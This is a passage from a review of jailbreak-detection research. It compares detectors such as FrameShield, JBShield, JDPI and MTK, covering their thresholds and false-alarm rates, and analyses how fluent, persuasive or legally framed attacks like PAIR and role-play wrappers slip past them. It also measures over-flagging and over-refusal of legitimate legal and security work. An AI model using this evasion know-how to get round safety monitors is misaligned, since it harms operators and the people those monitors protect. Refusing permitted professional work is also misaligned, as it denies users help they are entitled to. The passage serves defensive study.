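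WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, and some of the harmless ones use adversarial wording. Testing T3 on both groups would be a simple, direct way to measure how often it flags harmless prompts that share a source and style with attacks. Ganguly and colleagues instead used safe prompts from their usual collections. They did take both groups from the same source when they tested T3 on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. T3 caught 75% to 78% of the toxic prompts, but only after they refitted it to 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts.

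### Prototypes of harmful and benign prompts

Qiu and Li's detector, JDPI, shows how labels can help. Qiu and Li first adjust an embedding model so that prompts with the same label, harmful or benign, lie closer together than prompts with different labels. JDPI then compares each new prompt with prototypes, which are the centres of clusters within each class.

Adjusting the embeddings raised accuracy from about 79% to 94% on WildGuardMix and to 95% on WildJailbreak, a related collection. General-purpose embeddings probably place prompts close together when they share a subject or style, even if their purposes differ. T3 uses such embeddings without adjusting them.

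The WildJailbreak test is also closer to the problem of detecting disguised jailbreaks. All its prompts are adversarial in style, but 48% are harmless, so flagging the style wouldn't be enough. JDPI had an AUROC of 0.990, caught about 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Harmful and harmless prompts can therefore remain easy to separate even when their framing is similar. The total variation distance between the two groups is probably at least 0.9, so a detector trained on labelled examples could work well.

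The advantage mostly disappears on new datasets. Qiu and Li trained JDPI on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three, for 12 combinations in all. On average, its AUROC was 0.769, its false alarm rate was 33%, and it missed 26% of harmful inputs. Two of the 12 results are inflated because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts. Without those two, the average AUROC falls to about 0.73. In the same tests, an ordinary classifier using the same embeddings had a higher average false alarm rate (47%) but missed fewer harmful inputs (17%).

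Qiu and Li also tested JDPI on 160 harmless conversations that contain harmful or toxic vocabulary. When given the accumulated messages of each conversation, it flagged 45% of them, compared with none of 168 entirely benign conversations. Criminal lawyers and toxicologists would often use such vocabulary in harmless conversations.

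## Detecting the framing inside the model

T3 and JDPI use embeddings from separate models that don't answer the prompt. A detector can instead read the activations of the model that will answer, which should reflect how that model interprets the request. Only the model's operator can do this, so a company that rents access from another firm usually can't.

A prompt's activations mix its subject, style, purpose and much else, so FrameShield has to separate out the framing before checking it for anomalies. Most other detectors of this kind look for harmful intent, which is a poor predictor of which attacks will work.

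### Pairs that share a goal or a framing

Farzam and colleagues first built GoalFrameBench, a corpus of 6,269 prompts. Its harmful seed prompts come from PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another model answers it. The benign seeds come from JailbreakBench. For each seed, they had GPT-4.1 write up to ten versions with the same goal in a new framing, and up to ten with a new goal in the same framing. They also added every goal as a plain request.

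GoalFrameBench yields 86,824 pairs of prompts with a common goal and 89,419 with a common framing. The lease and Jupiter lecture versions of the carpet question, for example, would share a goal, while lease clauses about cleaning a carpet and clearing the gutters would share a framing. The training method requires only information about which prompts share a framing, so nobody has to describe what makes a framing legal or fictional.

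### Splitting the activations

The next component, ReDAct, is a small neural network attached to one layer of a language model. The language model's weights stay fixed. ReDAct turns the layer's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing.

Training makes the framing lists of two prompts similar if the prompts share a framing, and different if they don't. For each such pair, the loss is:

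loss = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two framing lists, each sⱼ is the similarity to a prompt with a different framing, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. Suppose the two lease clauses have a similarity of 0.9, and two unrelated prompts have similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 to the first clause. The loss is about 0.17. If the 0.9 and 0.7 were swapped, the loss would be about 2.2, and training would adjust the network to reduce it. The goal lists have a corresponding loss, based on the pairs that share a goal.

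The training objective has two more terms. One penalises overlap between a prompt's goal list and its framing list. The other requires a decoder to be able to rebuild the original activations from the two lists, so that ReDAct can't discard information. Training on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model took about four hours on a single NVIDIA H100 processor.

The separation is only partial. Farzam and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each list the goals and framings explain. In Llama-3-8B, framing explains 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal explains 18%. In Qwen3-4B, the figures are 29% and 20%. For Mistral-7B, two published tables give different figures, and in one the goal explains slightly more of the variation in the framing list than the framing does.

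Farzam and colleagues aim to separate goals from framings only partially. They argue that the two can't combine freely in fluent text, and that removing every trace of the goal might remove signals useful for detection. That is reasonable, but a high FrameShield score may therefore partly reflect what the prompt asks for.

### Scoring the framing

FrameShield passes its reference set, drawn from GoalFrameBench, through ReDAct and calculates the average framing list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ. It then decomposes Σ as UΛUᵀ to find the directions in which benign framings vary most. The columns of U are the directions, and Λ holds the variance along each one.

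A new prompt with framing list v then goes through two steps:

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (v − μ)

s = ‖z − PPᵀz‖²

The first step, whitening, measures how far the prompt lies from the average in each direction and divides that distance by the benign standard deviation in that direction. In the second step, FrameShield uses P to pick out the main directions, which together account for 80% of benign variation, and removes them. The anomaly score is the sum of the squares of what remains.

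Suppose a framing list had only three directions, with benign standard deviations of 6, 2 and 1. The variances are 36, 4 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 88% of the total variance, and FrameShield removes it.

| Prompt | Departure from the average | After whitening | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

If benign framings follow a bell curve in each direction, the 95th percentile of the score over the two remaining directions is about 6. FrameShield would pass A and flag B, even though A is about five times as far from the average as B. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which uses all three directions, would be 11 for A and 10 for B.

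Benign framings vary widely along the main directions, so FrameShield treats even a large departure from the average there as uninformative. For example, a direction might run from blunt questions to elaborate stories, and honest users write both. The score rises when a framing differs from the average in a way that benign framings seldom do.

The detector has two versions. One reads the model's last layer. The other reads whichever layer in the second half of the model best separates 125 benign prompts from 125 harmful ones, so it uses labelled attacks twice, first to train ReDAct and then to choose the layer.

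### Results against JBShield

The main comparison is with *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which checks a model's activations for two concepts: a "toxic" concept that distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones, and a "jailbreak" concept that distinguishes disguised requests from plain harmful ones. It flags a prompt only if both concepts are active. Because it learns them from 30 benign prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks for each attack family, it is a harm classifier rather than an anomaly detector.

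The table gives accuracy on GoalFrameBench.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

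The chosen-layer version beat JBShield on all eight models, by 28 points on Qwen2.5-7B but by one point on Llama3-8B. The last-layer version beat JBShield on seven models and lost by 15 points on Llama2-7B. Choosing a layer made results worse on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Farzam and colleagues attribute this to difficulty training ReDAct on some of those models' layers.

Farzam and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but accuracy and F1 give a rough estimate if we assume that half the test prompts were jailbreaks. If accuracy has its usual meaning, the last-layer version flagged about 80% of benign prompts on Llama2-7B. But Zhang and colleagues seem to use "accuracy" for the share of jailbreaks flagged, since they give a score of 0.00 to filters that catch nothing. If Farzam and colleagues did the same, the figure for Llama2-7B would be about 8%, but the chosen-layer version would have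 flagged roughly half the benign prompts on Qwen2-0.5B. Under either reading, FrameShield's false-alarm rate was far above its 5% target on at least one model.

The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing. Under both definitions, JBShield flagged about 30% to 40% of benign prompts on that model, while the chosen-layer version of FrameShield flagged less than 10%.

That gain shrinks when the goals change. Farzam and colleagues also built the reference set from some categories of goal, such as fraud, and tested the detector on others. The chosen-layer version's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B. Accuracy rose on three of the eight models, but the average fell from 0.81 to 0.74. A score based purely on framing should change little when only the goals change, so the large drops also suggest that information about the goal affects the score.

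In a second comparison, on the original PAIR prompts, the last-layer version scored 0.96 on Llama3-8B, against 0.77 for JBShield. This comparison is unreliable because, although the JBShield scores listed for the five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models all match figures in its own paper, three of them match its results on jailbreaks that users had shared online, not its PAIR results. On Vicuna-13B, for instance, FrameShield scored 0.89 against a listed 0.79 for JBShield, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.98 for JBShield on PAIR.

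PAIR is a useful test because its prompts are fluent, as a good legal framing would be. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found it the hardest of nine attack families for their outlier detector. At three layers of Llama-3-8B, the detector measures how closely the activations at each of the last five tokens align with the refusal direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from these 15 numbers to a cluster of harmless prompts and to a cluster of plainly harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both.

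That design suits a second detector because it leaves plainly harmful prompts to the first filter and looks for prompts that resemble neither group. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught every prompt in five of the nine families but only 58% of PAIR prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR's fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. A request written as a competent lease clause might be at least as hard to catch.

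### Were legal framings in the reference set?

It isn't clear whether FrameShield's reference set contains any legal text. The published examples from GoalFrameBench include film scripts, a novel in progress and a letter on behalf of a friend. One harmful seed prompt is framed as an authorised security test, which is a form of legal framing. But Farzam and colleagues do not name a category for contracts, leases or client briefs, and they have not released the full corpus.

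As with T3, legal text in the reference set would help genuine leases pass but could also hide jailbreaks written as leases. If there were enough of it, legal drafting might become one of the main directions FrameShield removes, and legal style would then add nothing to a prompt's score.

The benign prompts also make detection harder. The researchers made them by taking harmful prompts and replacing the goals with benign ones, so many harmless requests in the corpus have framings that imitate jailbreaks. In one example, a consultant on a film script asks about a character who cheats in exams, and in another, a consultant asks about a character who protects creative work from piracy. This is a much better test than comparing jailbreaks with ordinary chat, because an operator needs to tell such similar prompts apart.

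It is also hard to reconcile with FrameShield's premise that benign prompts present their goals differently from jailbreaks. A pure framing score couldn't separate two prompts with the same framing, so FrameShield must be detecting something else in these pairs. Some of the goal may remain in the framing list, as the figures on variation suggest. GPT-4.1 may also have changed the framing slightly when it changed the goal, perhaps by making the character "clever" instead of "cunning".

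Having GPT-4.1 write most of the corpus creates other problems. It worked from an existing framing each time, with instructions to produce something similar, so the thousands of prompts probably share a much smaller number of distinct framings. Many of the published examples end with the same kind of disclaimer about fiction. When GPT-4.1 refused to write a prompt, the researchers tried up to three times, so the corpus may lack the combinations it was most likely to refuse. Real lawyers paste in half a contract, leave typing errors and change the subject, so a reference set of tidy scenarios gives little indication of how FrameShield would score their prompts.

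Farzam and colleagues report no tests against adaptive attackers. Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield against three kinds of attack designed to evade it, and each kind succeeded no more than 4% of the time on average. Derya and Sunar later found that this robustness did not hold against an attacker who adapted more closely to the detector.

### Harmful intent and attack success

FrameShield's tests, like most studies of detectors, label a prompt as a jailbreak based on the goal its writer gave it, whether or not a model would have answered. But a missed attack does the operator no harm if the model refuses it, so the attacks that matter most are the ones that would have succeeded.

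*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores for harmful intent pick out those attacks. Harmful intent is a property of the request, but whether an attack succeeds also depends on which model receives it, how that model generates its answer, and who judges the answer.

They took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from JailbreakBench and wrote each one both plainly and inside a fixed template, which they call a wrapper. The five kinds of wrapper, spread evenly over both sets of goals, were fictional role play, a claim that the conversation is an authorised safety test, a simulated model without filters, a ready-made opening for the answer, and a research pretext. The claim of authorisation is a legal framing in the broad sense, and the research pretext comes close, but none of the wrappers uses legal text.

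Their intent score is based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a language model draws on the others. The researchers insert three learned vectors at a fixed place before the user's message and measure the attention from the prompt's last token to them. The fixed place matters because a wrapper changes the position and surroundings of everything in the user's message, so a score taken from there could change for reasons unrelated to harm. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts turns the measurements into a score, which therefore detects harm rather than framing.

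On Llama-3.1-8B, wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. It also made harmful goals harder to tell from benign ones, lowering the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

The score was also misleading about which wrapped requests would succeed. The 27 successful attacks usually scored lower than the 73 failed ones (AUROC 0.220). The table shows how this affected a filter whose threshold Luo and colleagues set using benign prompts.

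| Target false-alarm rate | Failed attacks blocked (of 73) | Successful attacks blocked (of 27) | Attacks let through | Share of those that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 100 | 27% |
| 5% | 31 (42.5%) | 4 (14.8%) | 65 | 35% |
| 10% | 59 (80.8%) | 8 (29.6%) | 33 | 58% |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocked 35 of 100 attacks, but only four of those would have produced harmful answers. It stopped 15% of the attacks that would have worked and about 43% of those that would have failed anyway.

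The filter still cut the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, and it caught about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have with the same number of false alarms. It missed many attacks simply because it wasn't sensitive enough. Luo and colleagues estimate that 53% of the successful attacks it missed would have got past it even without a wrapper, and that the reversed ranking accounts for only 24%.

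A plausible reason for the reversal is that the model's refusals and the intent score respond to similar evidence. When a request looks harmful, the model tends to refuse it and the score tends to be high, so the model mostly answers requests that look less harmful, whatever they ask for. The score also ranked the few plain harmful requests that succeeded below those that failed (AUROC 0.128), which fits this explanation. This would be the same selection effect as before, with the model's refusals acting as the earlier check.

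*HARC* (2026) reports that in some layers of a language model, the direction that represents harmfulness is nearly independent of the one that represents refusal, so an attack might suppress refusal whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrapping may weaken the features the intent score uses and separately change how the model decides whether to comply.

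### How far the reversal extends

The reversal does not depend on the inserted vectors. Luo and colleagues tried four other internal measurements, including one that inserts nothing and one based on how likely the model is to begin with a refusal. These measurements had AUROCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248, while Llama Guard was at chance (0.507).

On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, whose varied phrasing makes them less artificial than fixed templates, the main intent score predicted which attacks succeeded with an AUROC of 0.359, compared with 0.625 for Llama Guard. Perplexity, the only anomaly score compared, had an AUROC of 0.487, little different from chance. This is a reason to doubt that a prompt's oddity alone identifies the dangerous attacks.

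The main score ranked successes well below failures on Qwen2.5-7B (AUROC 0.163) but was near chance on Mistral-7B (0.491). Mistral answered 68% of the harmful requests when they were plain and 70% when they were wrapped, so the wrappers made little difference. Across seven published attack methods used against Llama, AUROCs ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 when Llama Guard judged the answers. Several of the confidence intervals include chance, but the score did not clearly rank successes above failures for any method.

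The main finding is based on only 27 successful attacks. Three of the five wrapper types had two successes each, so there is no separate result for claims of authorisation. In every type, though, the successful attacks had the lower average score. Automated judges also classified which attacks were successful. A second judge classified only 14 of the 27 answers as harmful, but the score's AUROC stayed at 0.220. The evidence that an intent score can rank successful attacks low is fairly strong for Llama-3.1-8B, but there is much less evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

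### A readout trained on outcomes

The same internal measurements can predict whether a harmful request will succeed if the training labels record success. Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on whether each harmful request had produced a harmful answer, and kept all versions of a goal together in either the training or the test data.

| Test | AUROC for predicting success |
|---|---|
| New goals, familiar wrappers | 0.930 |
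| A type of wrapper left out of training | 0.875 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.725 |

When this readout blocked as many prompts as the intent filter, only 6.2% of the attacks it let through succeeded. The information was available before the model generated any text, but the intent score had been trained to detect something else.

On the wrapped prompts, the readout's AUROC was 0.156 higher than that of a baseline using each wrapper type's success rate, so it was not just recognising the most effective wrappers. On WildJailbreak, it beat a TF-IDF classifier, which reached 0.651, by a much smaller margin. With the second judge's labels, the readout's AUROC on familiar wrappers fell to 0.883, and there was no longer enough evidence that it detected more than which wrappers tend to work.

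The result for an unseen wrapper may be too optimistic for attacks of a different kind, because all five wrappers are short fixed templates. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained similar classifiers on 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. The classifiers used the activations of a prompt's last token to predict whether the attempt would succeed. When the training data included every method, they were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on two others. When the researchers left out one of the ten most successful methods and tested on it, accuracy often fell below random guessing, except on a Mistral model with little safety training.

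Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. A readout trained on role play and invented authority may therefore be poor at predicting which jailbreaks written as lease clauses will succeed. An operator would have to include legal framings in the training data.

To collect that data, the operator must attack the model, judge its answers and repeat the process when the model changes, because the same prompt can succeed on one model and fail on another. The outcomes for Llama and Mistral differed on 49 of the 100 wrapped requests.

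All three AUROCs in the table also compare successful attacks with failed ones, so they don't measure how often the readout would flag an honest user. Because nearly every benign prompt is "likely to get an answer", the readout would need to work alongside a score that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Combining framing and intent

A framing detector and an intent detector each catch some requests that the other misses. The table shows how they would ideally respond to four requests if the reference set contained no leases.

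| Request | Framing score | Intent score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, asked plainly | Low | Low |
| Harmless, written as a lease clause | High | Low |
| Harmful, asked plainly | Low | High |
| Harmful, written as a lease clause | High | Lower than when asked plainly |

The framing score alone can't separate the two lease clauses. The intent score can, but the framing that gets the request answered also lowers that score, perhaps below the threshold. An operator could use a lower intent threshold for prompts with an unusual framing. The intent score still had an AUROC of 0.803 after wrapping, so it can still partly distinguish the honest lawyer from the impostor.

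JBShield already combines two signals in roughly this way, and its results show that the approach can flag harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play jailbreaks and replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones. JBShield should have passed them all, because the "toxic" concept should have been inactive. It flagged only 3% to 9% on three models, but about 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. On those two models, the role-play framing alone apparently activated both concepts. If legal framing had the same effect, most honest legal prompts would trigger the detector.

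If a test disguises only the harmful prompts, a detector can score well by detecting the disguise rather than the harm. When Luo and colleagues encoded harmful prompts as scrambled characters and left the benign ones in plain English, their detector had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of how evenly the characters were distributed, which doesn't depend on meaning, scored at least 0.997. When they encoded the benign prompts too, the detector's AUROC fell to chance. A test that compares jailbreaks written as contracts with ordinary chat would have the same flaw.

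Neither FrameShield's results nor those of Luo and colleagues show whether a framing score ranks successful attacks above failed ones. Successful attacks might score higher, because a framing strong enough to change the model's answer could also leave a larger trace in the activations. They might equally score lower if the framings that work best read most like ordinary professional writing. Repeating Luo and colleagues' paired design with legal documents in place of their templates would settle the question, if researchers used real lawyers' requests as the benign half and recorded the model's answers to the harmful half.

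## Thresholds and false alarms on real traffic

Researchers often set a detector's threshold using tidy instructions, while real users send fragments, pasted documents and text with typos. If real prompts look more unusual than the tidy ones, the detector will raise more false alarms than the operator planned.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They tested four detectors that use model internals, with windowed perplexity as a baseline, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The four were MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect (which measures how closely a prompt's activations align with a direction linked to refusal) and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations of 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts). The twelve attack families included optimised suffixes, translation, split-up requests, automated rewriting and persuasion. All were published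 attacks, and none was adapted to the detectors.

### How MTK scores a prompt

MTK's score depends on the order of a prompt's neighbours rather than on how far away they are. At each layer of the model, MTK takes the activations of the prompt's last token and sorts its 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half harmful, from nearest to farthest. It then records the average position of the ten nearest benign ones:

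r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

Here k is the number of benign neighbours (10 in MTK), and each m is the number of harmful reference prompts closer than its corresponding benign neighbour. If every m is 0, r is 5.5.

The invented example below uses three benign neighbours instead of ten. B stands for a benign reference prompt and H for a harmful one.

| Layer | Nearest reference prompts, in order | Positions of the benign ones | Average |
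|---|---|---|---|
| Early | H H B H B B | 3, 5, 6 | 4.7 |
| Middle | H H H H B B B | 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 |
| Late | B B H B | 1, 2, 4 | 2.3 |

A typical benign prompt would stay close to 2 in every layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* argues that a jailbreak tends to start near harmful prompts and drift toward benign ones in later layers, as the disguise takes effect.

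MTK then passes the list of averages to an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees built from benign prompts only. Each tree picks a layer and a cut-off value at random, splits the benign prompts into two groups, and repeats this within each group. An unusual prompt tends to end up alone after a few splits. The standard anomaly score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the prompt and c is the number expected for the tree's sample size. MTK's trees each use 512 benign prompts, for which c is about 11.6, so a prompt that averages 11.6 splits scores 0.5 and one that averages 6 scores 0.70.

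In tests by MTK's developers on Llama-2, the detector caught 95% of prompts from one suffix attack. It flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Both false-alarm rates were measured on kinds of text that are also in MTK's reference set. The ordinary prompts came from Dolly and the dangerous-sounding ones from OR-Bench, and the reference set contains 300 other prompts from Dolly and 200 from OR-Bench.

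### Thresholds that don't transfer

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users. The table shows the share flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
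| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false alarm rate was between 2.3 and 5.4 times the 5% target. Setting a threshold from only 200 prompts makes the rate vary by chance, but chance alone would push it above about 9% only one time in twenty. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

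Familiarity explains part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe, because both use Dolly prompts as references and so give other Dolly prompts low scores. It can't explain the results for windowed perplexity, which has no reference prompts. Real users' prompts also seem more varied than curated instructions.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead cut MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4% on other ToxicChat prompts. Detection also fell, because much of it had depended on a threshold that flagged too many real users' prompts. MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

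Thresholds calibrated on real prompts can work well in deployment. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. These systems are harm classifiers for a few dangerous subjects, so an anomaly detector's threshold might not transfer as well. Setting a threshold at 0.1% also takes 100,000 benign prompts if an operator wants 100 of them above it, so that a few odd ones don't determine where it falls.

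### Detection at 1% false alarms

The table gives the average detection rate across the twelve families at false-alarm rates of 5% and then 1%, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Model | MTK | GradSafe | HiddenDetect | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57.0% → 12.5% | 69.7% → 22.0% | 48.8% → 7.9% | 70.5% → 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 74.2% → 17.4% | 64.6% → 20.0% | 8.5% → 1.2% | 68.3% → 41.6% |
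| Mistral | 60.8% → 16.0% | 35.0% → 17.8% | 9.4% → 0.8% | 50.6% → 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 55.4% → 36.9% | 41.0% → 21.3% | 52.9% → 26.8% | 40.3% → 18.8% |

At the stricter setting, the best internal detector was a linear probe that classifies harm, which caught an average of 41.6% of attacks on Llama-3. On the same model, MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. MTK's best result was on Vicuna, where its false-alarm rate was 2.0%, twice the 1% target. The table isn't a fair ranking of the detectors, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect on every model and GradSafe on every model except Llama-2.

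The averages also hide large gaps between families. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model caught less than 20% of at least one large family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family. Small changes in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the suffix family that it had almost entirely missed on Llama-3. A lower threshold, which flagged 38 of the 500 benign prompts instead of 27, caught every attack in the family because their scores all fell in a narrow range just below the original threshold.

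Tehabsim and colleagues also checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three gave usable help. The detection rates therefore measure the share of attack prompts caught, not how much harm was prevented.

### Persuasive requests

The study's closest test of legal framing is three sets of persuasive paraphrases, which reword a harmful request to make it more convincing. Different language models wrote the sets, which contain 100 prompts in total. The table shows how many of them MTK caught at the 5% setting.

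| Model | Written by GPT-3.5 (19) | Written by GPT-4 (44) | Written by Llama-2 (37) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 14 (74%) | 30 (68%) | 9 (24%) | 53 |
| Llama-3 | 13 (68%) | 32 (73%) | 15 (41%) | 60 |
| Mistral | 7 (37%) | 26 (59%) | 12 (32%) | 45 |
| Vicuna | 10 (53%) | 21 (48%) | 10 (27%) | 41 |

Pooling the sets gives detection rates of 41% to 60%, which on every model is below MTK's average for the twelve families. The rates for individual sets are much less certain. Catching 14 of 19 prompts, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 91%.

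Fluency alone doesn't explain the low rates, because MTK caught 73% to 91% of PAIR prompts, which a language model also writes in fluent prose. Persuasion may be harder to detect because it gives the model a reason to comply without adding an elaborate scenario. If so, a well-made legal framing would be hard to detect for the same reason.

The study has no matching set of harmless requests in persuasive language, so we don't know how often the detector would flag honest people who explain why they need something. It also doesn't give detection rates for the persuasion families at 1% false alarms. Those rates would be no higher than the ones in the table, since the threshold would be stricter.

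### Changing the reference set

The choice of reference prompts can determine which attacks a detector catches. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference set from the same sources, with everything else fixed, the detection rate for the suffix family of attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's released code also gave unusually good results, ranking first by average AUROC among about 50 runs on three models and second on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer why those seeds were chosen.

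In a controlled experiment, they then replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with examples resembling the suffix family, refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. For comparison, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful prompts. Each figure in the table is an average over three reference sets.

| Model | Suffix family, ordinary replacements | Suffix family, matching replacements | Other 11 families, ordinary replacements | Other 11 families, matching replacements |
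|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The matching examples greatly improved detection of the suffix family on three models, but on Llama-3 and Vicuna, detection of the other families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral, detection of the suffix family didn't improve, and detection of the other families collapsed.

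This makes it risky to fix a gap by adding examples of the jailbreaks that the detector missed. If an operator added jailbreaks written as contracts to the harmful half of MTK's reference set, they would probably also become close neighbours of legitimate contracts, which could then score as anomalies. Resetting the threshold would hold the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but a larger share of the false alarms might come from lawyers' prompts.

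### One million prompts

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than catches. Suppose one million prompts contain 100 attacks, and the detector performs as well as the best internal result at 1% false alarms:

- Attacks caught: 100 × 41.6% ≈ 42
- False alarms: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

Only about one flag in 240 is an attack. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

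share of flags that are attacks = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If the detector still caught 42 attacks, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.004%, or one benign prompt in 24,000, for half the flagged prompts to be attacks. Nobody has shown that any of these detectors still catches 42% of attacks at that rate. MTK's developers report that it caught 74% of prompts from one suffix attack at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 19% at 0.1%.

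A badly calibrated threshold causes many more false alarms. MTK's false-alarm rate reached 27.2% on Mistral, which would mean about 272,000 false alarms per million prompts.

The 41.6% was also measured on whole attack families, so the detector could catch a larger or smaller share of the attacks that a first filter missed.

### When the false alarms fall on lawyers

Suppose 20,000 of the million prompts come from legal work. An overall false-alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms, which could include half of the legal prompts. The table shows several ways to reach the same overall rate.

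| Legal prompts flagged (of 20,000) | False-alarm rate on legal prompts | False-alarm rate on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 1.00% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 0.82% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 0.51% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0% |

An operator who looks only at the total number of false alarms can't tell these cases apart. A random test sample of 500 prompts would contain about ten legal prompts, so even a 25% false-alarm rate among them would add only two or three false alarms. The operator would have to collect legal prompts separately and report their false-alarm rate on its own.

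At a false alarm rate of 10%, a lawyer who sends 20 prompts a day would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm each day if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which examined models' refusals of legitimate security requests, found that refused requests clustered by meaning. On average, 32.7% of a refused request's ten nearest neighbours had also been refused, compared with 12.3% of an accepted request's. People who do the same kind of work every day may therefore run into the same error repeatedly.

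In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested classifiers for cyberattacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.71% of harmless security questions. When they instead asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts, it wrongly flagged fewer ordinary prompts (0.3%) but about twice as many security questions (14.09%).

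The gap is partly due to the weights Kramár and colleagues chose when they set the probe's threshold: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on security questions. They consider it acceptable to flag security questions occasionally. A law firm, or a company whose customers are mostly security teams, would probably choose different weights.

A higher threshold for legal prompts would reduce false alarms for lawyers, but it would also apply to attackers who use a legal framing. Basing the threshold on a verified account instead of the prompt's wording would avoid that weakness, though someone using a stolen account would still get the higher threshold.

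### Measured refusals in legal and security work

No published study appears to measure how often anomaly detectors flag genuine legal work. Several studies have measured model refusals, which can at least show whether safeguards treat professionals differently.

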